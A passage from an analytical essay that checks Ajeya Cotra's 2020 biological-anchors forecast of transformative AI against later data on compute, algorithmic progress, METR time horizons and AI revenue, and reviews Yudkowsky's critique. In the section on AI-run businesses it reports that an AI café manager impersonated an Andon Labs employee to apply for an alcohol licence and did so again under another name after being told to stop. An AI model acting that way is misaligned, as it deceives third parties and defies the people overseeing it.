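Later estimates are all higher than Cotra's but vary widely. An Epoch AI analysis from December 2022, which Hadshar cites, found a halving time of nine months, or about 2.5 times a year. The figure of 3 times a year means a halving about every seven and a half months. More recently, Epoch AI has put the rate at about 6 times a year, with wide uncertainty, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, has estimated 16 to 60 times. Sceptics argue that Epoch AI's estimates are too high because it confuses making existing kinds of models cheaper with making new, larger models better.

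One reason for the spread is that the gain from a new method depends on the size of the model. David Schneider-Joseph, who has commented on several of these forecasts, gives the example of the transformer, which outperforms older designs at the scale of today's models but does worse at small scales. A researcher could therefore measure a loss or a large gain, depending on the size of the models tested. Measurements can also overstate progress, because some ways of tuning a model work only for that model.

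Cotra's model depends on the gain at around 10³¹ FLOP or more, tens of thousands of times beyond the largest run of 2025. No one has trained anything at that scale, so even a perfect measurement of the past five years would leave that gain uncertain. The size of her error is much less clear than its direction.

The table puts her inputs beside the later estimates, with the rates of growth as yearly multiples.

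| Input | 2020 forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run of 2025 | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Cost of that run | $1 billion | about $130 million to $400 million |
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Doubling time of FLOP per dollar | 2.5 years | 2.3 to 2.95 years |
| Growth in the cost of the largest run | 4 times a year to 2025, then 1.4 | about 2.6 times a year |
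| Gain from better algorithms | 1.2 to 1.4 times a year | about 3 times a year, with estimates up to 60 |

By 2025, effective compute was about 50 times what Cotra's model forecast for the medium-horizon anchor, a level the model does not reach until 2029. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from algorithms since a base year, here 2020. The model multiplies 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP by an algorithmic gain of 5.7 over five years, which gives about 2.3 × 10²⁷. The measured figures are 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a gain of 243, which give about 1.2 × 10²⁹.

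On these numbers, developers were about four years ahead of the forecast in 2025. Most of the change from a forecast of 2050 to one of 2030 comes from assuming that the fast growth of the past few years will continue, rather than from this lead.

### Davidson's feedback loop and Crox's update

Cotra recalled in 2022 that she had put little thought into the model's fixed trends in chips, algorithms and spending, and suggested modelling how progress responds to investment in research. Tom Davidson did this in his 2023 model of AI "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of the world's work to being able to do all of it.

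In Davidson's model, each increase in effective compute lets AI perform a larger share of tasks, weighted by what people earned from them in 2020. Some of those tasks are research on chips and algorithms, so AI speeds up the development of its successors before it can do every task. Once AI can do about 20% of the tasks in AI research, the model's investors realise AI's potential and raise their spending as fast as they can.

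For software, the model uses this relationship:

growth in efficiency = (growth in research effort)^1.25

If research effort doubles, algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.4. In the original settings, research effort grows by about 18% a year before AI makes a difference, so algorithms improve by a factor of only about 1.2 a year. Davidson added a feedback loop, but it started from a rate of algorithmic progress as slow as Cotra's.

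According to Astral Codex Ten, the feedback loop moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The change is no larger because the loop does little until AI can do a substantial share of research, and with the original settings AI doesn't reach the 20% mark until 2036. Davidson's central estimate was that going from 20% to 100% would require another four orders of magnitude of effective compute. That would take ten years at the early growth rate of about 2.5 times a year, but it takes about four with the loop running.

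In 2025, John Crox reran Davidson's model with newer data to estimate the date of full automation. This is when AI could do any task that people did in 2020 at a competitive cost, with at most a year of preparation. The original model had put this at about 2040. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that Crox got 2030 using Epoch AI's numbers, and Alexander treated this as strong evidence that inaccurate growth rates had skewed the earlier forecasts.

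Crox had made two changes. Using Epoch AI's growth rates moved the forecast for full automation from 2040 to late 2034. He also estimated that the AI systems of 2024 could already do 1% to 10% of AI research tasks, with a central estimate of 2.5%. Since the model links the share of tasks to effective compute, this reduced the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³² FLOP, assuming 2022 algorithms. On its own, this change moved the date to 2032. The two changes together gave late 2028, and an average over faster and slower scenarios gave 2030.

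The distinction matters for scoring Cotra because Epoch AI's growth rates are rough measurements, while the 2.5% is a judgement about what AI could do in 2024. Crox called it the more debatable change. The 2.5% figure reduces the requirement, which nobody can measure yet, by a factor of 5,000. Better data on spending, chips and algorithms account for only about half of the move from 2040 to around 2030.

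### What the growth rate does to the date

Alexander and Crox give different figures for how fast the older models predicted effective compute would grow. Alexander wrote that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to get 3.6 times better every year, and that it actually got 10.7 times better. Crox gave about 2.5 times a year for Davidson's original settings and about 12 times for the measured rate.

The lower figure for the old models is almost certainly right. Cotra's own inputs for the years after 2025 can be multiplied out for the medium-horizon anchor:

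1.32 (chip prices) × 1.41 (spending) × 1.41 (algorithms) ≈ 2.6 times a year

Alexander's 3.6 also appears in his article as the measured growth in training compute before any gain from algorithms. He multiplies that growth by 3.0 to get roughly 10.7. He probably took the 3.6 from the wrong column. The difference between 10.7 and 12 matters less, since it comes from slightly different estimates of the growth in training compute.

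Cotra assumed that spending would grow about fourfold a year until 2025, so effective compute in her model grew about 7.4-fold a year over the first five years, rather than 2.5-fold or 3.6-fold. This is why the forecast for 2025 was not far off. The slow rate applies to the decades after 2025, when most of the required growth in effective compute is still to come.

A simple calculation shows how sensitive the date is to this rate. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, and the median requirement for the medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10³⁴, so the gap is 11 orders of magnitude. The time needed to close it is

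years = 11 ÷ log₁₀(growth per year)

At 2.5 times a year, this gives about 28 years, or 2048. Alexander's 3.6 would give 20 years, or 2040, and 10.7 gives about 11 years, or 2031. With the same brain-based estimate and starting point, changing the rate alone can therefore move the date from the late 2040s to the early 2030s.

This arithmetic assumes that growth never slows. If the cost of the largest run started at $400 million in 2025 and grew by a factor of 2.6 each year, it would be about $120 billion in 2031 and would reach Cotra's ceiling of 1% of American GDP about a year later. With growth of 10.7 times a year, the final run would use around 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP of actual computation. Crox thought energy supply could become a serious constraint at about 10²⁹ FLOP, and chip production and a data shortage at about 10³⁰. For such reasons, he assumed in his main scenario that growth in training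 compute and algorithmic progress would both slow.

Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress matter even more. If algorithmic progress cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year, it would reach the medium-horizon anchor's limit of a 1,000-fold reduction by 2026. The next table repeats the hand calculation for this anchor, changing only the rate of algorithmic progress and the limit. Chip prices and spending still follow her 2020 forecast.

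| Gain from algorithms | Crossing year with her limit | Crossing year without a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times a year (Cotra) | 2044 | 2042 |
| 1.7 times a year (Hernandez and Brown) | 2044 | 2039 |
| 3 times a year | 2044 | 2032 |
| 6 times a year | 2044 | 2029 |

With the limit in place, faster algorithmic progress leaves the date at 2044, because algorithms reach the limit sooner and the developer then has to wait for cheaper chips and larger budgets. The long-horizon and evolution crossings don't move either, but the short-horizon crossing moves from 2036 to 2034 and the genome crossing from 2043 to 2039.

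Alexander wrote that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current views. The table supports this only if the correction also removes the limit on how far algorithms can improve. For the crossing to happen in 2032, algorithms would have to reduce the computation needed by a factor of nearly 800,000 in twelve years. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, but the measured gain of a few hundred times since 2020 is little evidence for a reduction that large. Cotra judged separately how fast algorithms would improve and how far they could improve, and only the first judgement has clearly proved wrong.

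At one of the highest estimates of algorithmic progress, 16-fold a year with no limit, the medium-horizon anchor becomes affordable in 2026. At 60-fold, it was affordable by about the end of 2024. Either the anchor is badly wrong, these rates do not carry over to a transformative model, or somebody could already have trained one. A rate measured on existing tasks can't simply go into Cotra's formula, as she argued when she used a slower rate than Hernandez and Brown's.

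### What the critics of the inputs got right

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, argued that Cotra's elaborate model rested mostly on one assumption, that Moore's Law would continue. Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but people often use the name loosely for the falling price of computation. If that price falls for long enough, any computing requirement becomes affordable, even one based on all of animal evolution.

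Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, such as Cotra's that no meteor will hit the Earth first, and that her model is still useful for calculating a date given those assumptions. He added that AGI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's Law breaks down, so the assumption about Moore's Law didn't matter much in the end.

Both positions make sense because they apply to versions of the model with different forecasts of algorithmic progress. With Cotra's 2020 inputs, Nostalgebraist was right that much depended on chip prices. If they stopped falling in 2025, the medium-horizon anchor would not become affordable this century, because spending would hit its ceiling while still far short of the requirement. With algorithms improving threefold a year without limit, the same halt in chip prices moves the date it becomes affordable only from 2032 to 2034.

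Nostalgebraist also briefly pointed to that forecast, noting that it came from one paper about image classifiers and that Cotra had admitted to spending little time on it. He praised her openness but complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. Alexander concluded that Nostalgebraist had been wrong about Moore's Law but right that a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses.

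Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argued that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for the halving times of chip prices and algorithms. Cotra had given a wide probability distribution to the computation that TAI requires, and Hobbhahn thought the halving times should have been distributions too, and should have changed over time. He also expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra had, though he had two more years of data to go on.

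Treating growth rates as fixed matters more in longer forecasts, because errors in the rates compound. If the starting requirement is wrong by a factor of 100, it is still wrong by a factor of 100 twenty years later. But if algorithms improve by a factor of 3 each year and the forecaster assumed 1.4, the error is about twofold after one year and roughly 2,000-fold after ten. A model that includes uncertainty about the starting requirement but treats the growth rates as known will put too little probability on very early and very late dates. Alexander agreed, and suggested that a formal sensitivity analysis on distributions of this kind might have shown how much depended on algorithms. Readers could change the rates in Cotra's spreadsheet, but the headline probabilities did not include uncertainty about them.

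After Alexander's article appeared, Schneider-Joseph raised a different problem in the comments, about the year from which the model starts counting algorithmic progress. Alexander passed it on in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that artificial systems were about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that she had drawn on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, along with the energy efficiency of the V100 chip. Most of these have nothing to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040.

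If he is right, the starting requirement was never really a figure for "2020 algorithms", although the model subtracts progress from it as if it were. The objection doesn't change Alexander's growth rates. Alexander didn't answer it, but asked whether everyone had missed the point. Its effect again depends on the growth rate. An error of one order of magnitude in the starting requirement equals about two and a half years of growth at the 2.6 times a year in Cotra's model, and about one year at 10.7.

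## What AI systems can do, measured against the anchors

Nobody can yet measure how much computation transformative AI requires, but each training run that doesn't produce it counts against the lowest estimates. The abilities of the resulting models are also a clue to which higher estimates are plausible.

### Where the largest training run falls

Grok 4 is the largest training run with a public compute estimate. If algorithms improved by a factor of 3 each year, that run was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This is 12 times the lifetime anchor's median and about one eightieth of the short-horizon anchor's. The medium-horizon anchor, which Cotra weighted most heavily, is about 250,000 times Grok 4's figure.

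Other summaries give different medians. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, puts the short-horizon median at 10³² FLOP, ten times the figure in Cotra's text. Grok 4 falls short of CeSIA's figure by a factor of about 800.

The placing depends heavily on how fast algorithms improved. The table keeps Grok 4's actual computation and changes only that rate.

| Gain from algorithms | Effective compute of Grok 4 | Highest median passed | Next median, and the shortfall |
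|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times a year (Cotra) | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | none | lifetime, 4 times |
| 1.7 times a year (Hernandez and Brown) | 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP | none | lifetime, 1.4 times |
| 2.5 times a year | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | lifetime | short-horizon, 200 times |
| 3 times a year | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | lifetime | short-horizon, 80 times |
| 6 times a year | 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP | lifetime | short-horizon, 2.6 times |
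| 16 times a year | 5 × 10³² FLOP | short-horizon | genome, 6 times |
| 60 times a year | 4 × 10³⁵ FLOP | medium-horizon | long-horizon, 260 times |

At 3 times a year, the absence of transformative AI in 2025 is weak evidence about the model as a whole. Cotra's forecast reaches this level of effective compute between about 2029 and 2031, depending on the anchor, and gives a roughly 6% to 9% chance of transformative AI by then. She therefore put the probability that a training run of this size would not be enough to produce it at more than 90%. The lifetime anchor loses at least half of its probability, which reduces its weight from 5% to under 3%, while the higher anchors hardly change.

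Cotra doubted low requirements partly because AI would already be earning much more if so little computation were enough. That argument has weakened since 2020, as AI revenue has grown very fast. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin (2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $47 billion in May 2026. He expected Anthropic and OpenAI together to pass $200 billion by the end of the year. Her other main objection, that neural networks need far more examples than people do, has held up better. Wiblin still lists learning from few examples among the abilities that current models may lack.

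A more serious test comes at about 10³¹ FLOP, where the short-horizon anchor gives a 50% chance of success. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, the rate Alexander quotes, the largest training run will reach that level around the spring of 2027. Some developers may already be closer than Grok 4 was, but there are no public estimates of the computation used to train the closed models that led the field in 2026. Wiblin repeats a rumour that Anthropic's Mythos has about five times as many parameters as the company's earlier Opus models. If the training data grew in proportion, Mythos would have taken about 25 times as much computation to train, but outsiders don't know how much the Opus models took.

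### Two quantities called a horizon

Cotra's three neural-network anchors differ only in effective horizon length, which is a different measure from the "time horizon" used in the best-known measurement of AI progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a time horizon for each leading model. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time.

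AI Futures Project's *Beyond the last horizon* traces the idea of horizons back to Cotra's report, the earliest discussion its authors know of. But her effective horizon length describes how a model gets feedback during training, while METR's time horizon describes how well a finished model performs. A model trained to predict the next word, with an effective horizon of about a second, may still do a day's work by stringing its predictions together.

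The short-horizon anchor is the hypothesis that a network about as powerful as a brain could become transformative if trained with feedback that arrives within 17 minutes. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander confused this training horizon with the length of the tasks a model can do. He wrote that METR's results show AI systems doing most tasks that take people seconds, moving through the hours and about to reach a day, and so "the 'seconds' anchor is ruled out". Refuting the anchor would require training such a network with around 10³¹ FLOP and finding that it wasn't good enough. If models trained mainly on short-horizon feedback can already do day-long tasks, that is evidence for the anchor.

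Alexander also doubted that AI would need a horizon of years, because people can split most projects into shorter pieces. He cited a guess by the AI Futures team that AI could seriously begin to improve itself with a horizon of a few weeks to a few months, and concluded that Cotra's seconds, hours and years were all off by at least a factor of ten. That guess is about task length too, so it doesn't bear directly on her anchors. He added that the error mattered little, since the model's estimates "barely change" if only the medium-horizon anchor is kept. That somewhat understates the change, since in the hand calculation this anchor alone gives 2044, eight years before the full model's median.

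### What METR measured

METR collects tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning, and times skilled people on them. It then gives the same tasks to AI models and fits a curve to each model's successes and failures to find the task length, measured in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. According to Wiblin, this length doubled about every seven months until mid-2024 and has doubled about every four months since.

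By July 2026, the best models could often complete tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours. They had also reached the top of METR's scale, because METR had not managed to build standardised tasks too long for them to complete. If the length of tasks they could complete kept doubling every four months, an eightfold increase each year, models would reach a working month (about 170 hours) in the second half of 2027 and a working year (about 2,000 hours) in the second half of 2028. METR could not confirm either milestone with its existing tasks.

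The measured values are also rough. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a researcher refitted the results under other reasonable assumptions. Most of the changes lowered recent horizons at 50% reliability, and they often raised those at 80%. The new values generally stayed within the original confidence intervals, which are very wide. The researcher was least sure about errors in the estimated task lengths, which affect everything else.

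Even an exact time horizon would be easy to misread. The people METR hires see each codebase for the first time, and Wiblin thought that an employee who knew the software well might need as little as a tenth of the time for some tasks. A 16-hour task would then take the person the AI might replace less than two hours. The 50% success rate is also an average across tasks. By METR's rule of thumb, a model at its 50% horizon always completes about a third of the tasks, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest, so running it again helps only with the middle third.

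### Length of task and speed of feedback

The type of task may matter more than its length. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) looks at software tasks that need few new ideas and have results that are easy to check. It estimated that the 50% horizon on these tasks was between a month and several years as of March 2026, about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks. The writer had expected a factor of four. On a random selection of the work inside AI companies, the horizon looked two or three times shorter than METR's. The same models in March 2026 could therefore have a horizon of a few hours or of more than a month, depending on the type of task.

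Redwood Research attributes the long horizons to a loop in which the AI writes tests, changes the program, sees which tests fail, and tries again for as long as the user will pay. Bad decisions do little harm because later tests expose them. Developers can also use the same easy-to-run tests to reward a model during training.

Cotra described something close to this in 2020. She expected networks trained on short horizons, with methods much like those of the time, to be able to automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of paid work. Her examples included customer service, research assistance and routine programming. For programming, she suggested rewarding a model when its code ran without errors and passed tests, some of which the model might write itself. She made the prediction when code-completion tools were only "a little bit useful", and it has held up well.

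The loop is also why METR's number is a poor guide to the horizon anchors. A program that would take a person a year to write may come with tests that run in a minute, so feedback is quick even though the task is long. Success on such programs is evidence that AI can do a lot with fast feedback. It is much weaker evidence about work where nobody knows for months whether a decision was right, the kind Cotra thought might require long horizons.

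Redwood Research found a large gap between the two kinds of work in its own trials. On two big software projects, each estimated to take one person 3 to 30 years, the AI did 3 to 12 months of useful work after an hour or two of human guidance, although the code was of low quality. On a hard problem in AI research, it made about as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. It was bad at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue, and it spent most of its time on small adjustments. The writer thought this kind of judgment was improving substantially more slowly than the general ability to carry out tasks.

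Nobody outside the laboratories can work out the effective horizon of current training either. Developers first train a model to predict text, then have it attempt whole problems and reward the successful attempts. By Cotra's reasoning about mixtures, the effective horizon depends heavily on the proportions of each kind of data. If 1% of the data comes from attempts that last ten subjective hours and the rest has a horizon of one second, the average is about six minutes, which falls under the short-horizon anchor. If the share is 10%, the average is an hour, which falls under the medium-horizon anchor.

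Finally, some of the rise in METR's numbers did not come from training compute. From 2024, developers let models reason at length before answering, which takes computation every time somebody uses the model. Cotra's model has no term for that computation. Wiblin feared it would make AI more expensive than human labour. He changed his mind after another Redwood Research analysis found that an AI's successful work on METR's tasks still cost about 3% as much as a person's, even as the tasks got longer.

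### Is transformative AI near?

A model can improve a great deal without being transformative in the report's sense, which requires the world economy to grow by 20 to 30% a year. Cotra, who later used a lower threshold, described two ways a single model could meet this one. It could replace people in a large share of all jobs, or it could act as an "automated scientist/engineer", speeding up research by much more than ten times, so that some other technology raised growth within a few years.

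The first route requires AI to do whole jobs, but there is much better evidence that it can do separate tasks. OpenAI's GDPval test covers well-defined computer tasks from 44 professions. When it came out in September 2025, the best models beat human professionals about 40% of the time. By the summer of 2026, according to Wiblin, graders preferred the human's answer to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time. AI systems did the later grading, and human graders might have been less generous to the model, but that probably doesn't explain all of such a large change.

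Models do worse when they have to decide for themselves what needs doing. In the Vending-Bench 2 simulation, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. The best final balance by any model rose from about $1,000 to about $10,000 in a year, but Vending-Bench 2 estimates that a good human player could make over $60,000. On AA-Briefcase, which imitates a month of office work with thousands of messy files, the leading model met every requirement of a task about 3% of the time.

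The company Andon Labs put AI in charge of real businesses. The AI manager of its café in Stockholm hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but sometimes failed to order food. It also impersonated an Andon Labs employee while applying for an alcohol licence, and did so again under another name after being told to stop. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. A shop in San Francisco lost $30,000 in about three months, mostly to rent. Many cafés run by people fail too, and Wiblin was impressed that these businesses worked at all. He said AI had gone from "catastrophic failure to mere failure" at messy work. Nobody has a measure that could show whether AI's performance on messy work is catching up with its performance on tidy tasks or falling further behind.

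The best evidence for the second route comes from AI research at AI companies, and the companies themselves supply most of it. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude wrote 80% of the code the company merged into its software, and that each employee was shipping eight times as much code as 18 months before. Claude's success rate on difficult, open-ended programming tasks had risen from 10% to about 75% in nine months.

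Anthropic's figures on choosing what to research are less impressive. An AI judge rated Mythos's proposed direction better than the researchers' in 64% of cases where they believed they had taken a wrong turn, and in 20% of cases where they thought they had chosen well. Eight times as much code does not mean research is eight times faster, because writing code is only part of AI research, and it becomes a smaller part of the researchers' day as Claude takes it over.

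If AI research has accelerated, new models should improve faster. On Anthropic's capabilities index, Mythos represented roughly six months of progress in three months. Over the next two months, while Anthropic's staff used Mythos heavily in their research, progress appeared to return to its old rate. Wiblin attributes the jump to Mythos being an unusually large model, and expects similar jumps whenever a company trains a bigger one. He warned that two data points two months apart can't settle the matter. They are still evidence against the idea that Mythos had already permanently doubled the pace of research.

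The economy as a whole shows no sign of transformation. Combined revenue of $200 billion would be less than 0.2% of world output, which still grows by about 3% a year. Customers presumably get more value from AI than they pay for, but 20% growth would add more than $20 trillion to world output in a single year.

### The case for 2045 to 2050, and the reply

Someone can accept all the evidence of rapid progress and still expect transformative AI, by the economic definition, between 2045 and 2050. AI's rapid progress in software may be an exception, because programs are easy to check. If training on checkable problems does little for other kinds of work, AI could become a superhuman programmer and stay mediocre at running a small business. Hardware could also slow progress, because the number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year, according to Wiblin. AI companies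 have got around this by taking chips and memory from other uses, but there may be little left to take by around 2030.

On the strict reading of Cotra's definition, slow adoption by businesses would delay economic growth but not the arrival of TAI, so it is a weaker argument for a late date than it seems.

The long-horizon anchor's median is nearly nine orders of magnitude above Grok 4's effective compute. If growth in effective compute falls back to the 2.6 times a year in Cotra's model, and algorithms never hit a limit, the largest training run reaches that level in about 2047. At the recent rate of 10.7 times a year, it does so in about 2034. A date in the late 2040s therefore fits with a very high compute requirement and a sharp slowdown that starts soon.

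The reply is that AI doesn't have to master every job before it speeds up AI progress, because once it can do AI research, it can help produce the systems that do everything else. One commenter on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) thought the original report's dates were too late mainly because it left out this feedback loop, which Davidson later added. Redwood Research puts the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, about twice its earlier figure.

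How soon the rest would follow depends on how much extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. They would still need computation for their experiments, and Wiblin reads Anthropic's documentation for Mythos as implying that the company considers computation much more important than staff. Anthropic's research team has grown from tens of people to thousands without radically speeding up progress. One researcher told him that work that took a year of a PhD a decade ago now takes an afternoon, yet the field has advanced at a roughly constant pace, perhaps because the remaining problems are harder. Wiblin thought replacing all of Anthropic's staff with AI might only double the rate of progress, or might multiply it by 10 or 20.

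Even a doubling would make the late date much earlier. Suppose that growth in effective compute has fallen to 2.6 times a year, and that automated research then doubles the pace in 2030, to about 6.8 times a year. The largest run would reach the long-horizon median in about 2038 instead of 2047. The date would stay at 2045 or later only if the doubling came in about 2043 or later.

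## The dispute over whether the method could work

The calculations so far assume that the computation in a brain is some guide to the computation a machine would need. Eliezer Yudkowsky denied this in his December 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. The essay is a series of mostly imaginary conversations between him and other forecasters, set in years from 1988 to 2020. In the last one, he argues with a character called OpenPhil, who defends Cotra's report. The character's answers are only Yudkowsky's guesses at what Open Philanthropy would say.

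The essay makes four claims without separating them: brains and AI systems use computation so differently that a figure for one is no guide to the other; earlier forecasts based on biology failed; researchers will find new methods before brute force becomes affordable; and Cotra's median of 2050 is too late. Someone could agree that 2050 is too late and still think that brains are a useful guide, and several of Cotra's defenders have come to hold roughly that view.

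### Watts and FLOP

Yudkowsky argued that comparing brains and computers by FLOP is as useless for forecasting AGI as comparing them by power consumption. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but this doesn't imply that the first AGI will use 20 watts, or that AGI should have arrived once engineers could supply a computer with that much power, because neurons use energy to pump ions across membranes and chips use it to switch transistors. In his view, the FLOP comparison seems better only because we don't know how a brain uses computation or how the first AGI will.

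In his view, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate only the first from past trends. The brain provides one data point, the computing power that evolution needed, but evolution worked very differently from an engineer.

Karnofsky answered that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if power use tracked AI's abilities the way computation does. For example, AI would have to improve reliably as it used more power, and reach insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's power consumption.

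Alexander had used an analogy to express the worry on Astral Codex Ten in 2022. A Victorian scientist wants to predict when people will build spaceships. He notices that the Moon travels through space, looks up its diameter, and extrapolates the growth of ships from kayaks to ocean liners to find when they will be as big as the Moon. His data on ships may be excellent, but a ship's size doesn't determine whether it can travel through space.

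Progress since 2020 supports using computation as a yardstick. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten in 2026 that the improvement has come from more computation, and that better methods have multiplied its effect. This shows that more computation brings more ability, but Cotra's argument also requires that ability become transformative at the amount of computation estimated from the brain, and we learn little about that from the progress so far.

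### The record of earlier forecasts

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec used what was known about the retina to estimate that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second. He expected supercomputers to match that by about 2010 and human-level AI to arrive at around the same time. Supercomputers had passed that speed by 2002, sooner than he expected, but human-level AI did not arrive around 2010.

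The OpenPhil character says Moravec went wrong by counting the computation needed to run a brain and leaving out the much larger amount needed to train one. Yudkowsky replies that this is obvious only in hindsight. In 1988, most AI programs weren't neural networks, and researchers could train networks only about three layers deep. Moravec had no way of knowing that the field would later use vast amounts of computation for training, and Cotra could be missing something equally hard to see.

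That is a good reason for caution, but "never works" rests on very few cases. One biological forecast in the essay, from around 2006, estimated the computation of evolution at 10⁴³ operations and concluded only that AGI was far away. Ray Kurzweil's forecast, that a $1,000 computer would match the brain in 2023, wasn't yet due in 2021. The dated forecasts that had clearly failed by then were Moravec's and one for 2020 that Yudkowsky had made as a teenager.

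Karnofsky didn't count Moravec's forecast as a failure. Allowing for errors in the estimate, it pointed to roughly 2010 to 2020, at a time when most people would have said that AI was nowhere close. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, Moravec's central date of 2010 will have been 20 years too early, in a forecast that looked 22 years ahead. That would be a bad error for anyone who planned around 2010, but using the forecast would still have been better than ignoring the subject.

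Yudkowsky also cited a law he credits to Charles Platt, that people always forecast strong AI to be thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 forecast of 2050 fits exactly, and Yudkowsky joked that her adjustable inputs must have helped. Other forecasts fit the law less closely. Karnofsky's median was 40 years away, and he knew people who had read the same report and settled on 15 or less. One reader fitted a line to a collection of past forecasts and found that it implied a gap of more than 30 years for a forecast made in 2020. When he left out the forecasts for dates after 2100, the median gap was 25 years.

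Alexander raised the same worry on Astral Codex Ten in 2022. He pointed out that the anchors differ enormously, yet four of the six give dates within twenty years of 2050, which is also when everyone else expected human-level AI. When he changed the weights, cut the spending ceiling to a tenth of Cotra's, and assumed slower progress in chips and faster progress in algorithms, the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065.

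His changes partly cancelled one another, however, and the limits on algorithmic progress reduced the effect of the one that would have brought the date forward. If algorithms improve threefold a year without limit, the medium-horizon anchor alone gives 2032. Cotra's model could produce dates far from 2050, but not with the inputs that seemed reasonable to most people in 2020. Those inputs may well have reflected a shared sense of which dates were sensible.

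### New methods before brute force

Yudkowsky based his case for an earlier date on how research progresses, with little reference to brains. He argued that researchers look for the cheapest way to reach the next result, and that what they learn accumulates. He expected that if AGI arrived in 2040, it would use a method nobody knew in 2021. AGI in 2025 might use a known method, but Cotra's estimate of the cost would then have been wrong.

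This argument gives early arrival two chances:

P(early) = P(*D*) + (1 − P(*D*)) × P(*N*)

If deep learning has a 30% chance of succeeding well before Cotra's date, and a new method has a 40% chance of doing so if deep learning doesn't, the probability of early arrival is 58%, although neither route is likely on its own. These numbers are only an illustration, since Yudkowsky gave none. With 10% and 15% instead, the total is under 24%, and the argument no longer favours an early date.

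Cotra had considered new methods in her report, although Yudkowsky wrote as if she had not. She wrote that once one route to transformative AI is affordable, somebody may well get there by that route or any cheaper one, which would make her probabilities too low. She still treated them as central estimates because other problems, such as a lack of training data, could make them too high. She and Yudkowsky therefore disagreed about how large the effect of new methods would be.

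Yudkowsky's objection to how Cotra represented algorithmic progress is better. She assumed that every two to three years, better algorithms halve the computation needed. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky applied that rate to the past. It implies that methods from before 2017 could have matched GPT-2 with about twice the computation, and that the methods of 2006 could have played Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times as much computation as AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat top professionals. But in 2006 researchers didn't know how to train a network with a dozen layers, and making the network larger wouldn't have helped.

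A halving time for the compute a task requires makes sense only if the old method could do the task with a feasible amount of compute. When a new method makes a task possible for the first time, there is no meaningful figure for how much compute it saves. Cotra recognised this in principle, distinguishing steady improvements from breakthroughs that turn an "impossible" task into a feasible one, but the rate in her model describes only steady improvements.

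Yudkowsky also argued that even a small change in methods would make Cotra's numbers obsolete if it cut the computation needed by more than half every two years. His example was the mixture of experts, a way of building a large network out of smaller ones, though he doubted it would lead anywhere. Algorithms have improved much faster than a halving every two years, so by this standard he was right. But Cotra's defenders can accept the same measurement, enter the faster rate in her spreadsheet and keep the method.

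In 2026, Alexander judged on Astral Codex Ten that no new paradigm had arrived and that deep learning had produced results sooner than Cotra expected. He therefore called Yudkowsky's two-route argument for dates before 2050 "basically on the mark", but credited Cotra for betting that progress would stay smooth and measurable.

One of Yudkowsky's more specific guesses looks worse. He suspected that if developers scaled up the exact GPT architecture to the size of a brain, it would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. The relationship between computation and performance has mostly held since then, with no sign of a plateau at that point. His guess hasn't been tested directly, though, because nobody has trained a network with 300 trillion parameters and today's models also go through kinds of training that GPT-3 didn't.

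### Bounds instead of a date

That guess was Yudkowsky's answer to the main defence of the report. According to this defence, if developers could get transformative AI by brute force at a known price, the date when they could afford it would be a soft upper limit, because any cheaper method would only bring the date forward. Karnofsky had made this case a month earlier. He conceded that developers almost certainly wouldn't build transformative AI by blind trial and error on long tasks, that computation probably wasn't the only obstacle, and that the model left out factors that would obviously matter. He compared the model unfavourably with climate models, which try to include every major influence on temperature. He took from it a range of defensible probabilities for three dates.

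| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he found reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

He reasoned that by 2060 developers would be "swimming in compute" and would have had 40 years to solve everything else, so anyone who gave less than a 25% chance would have to explain what was still in the way.

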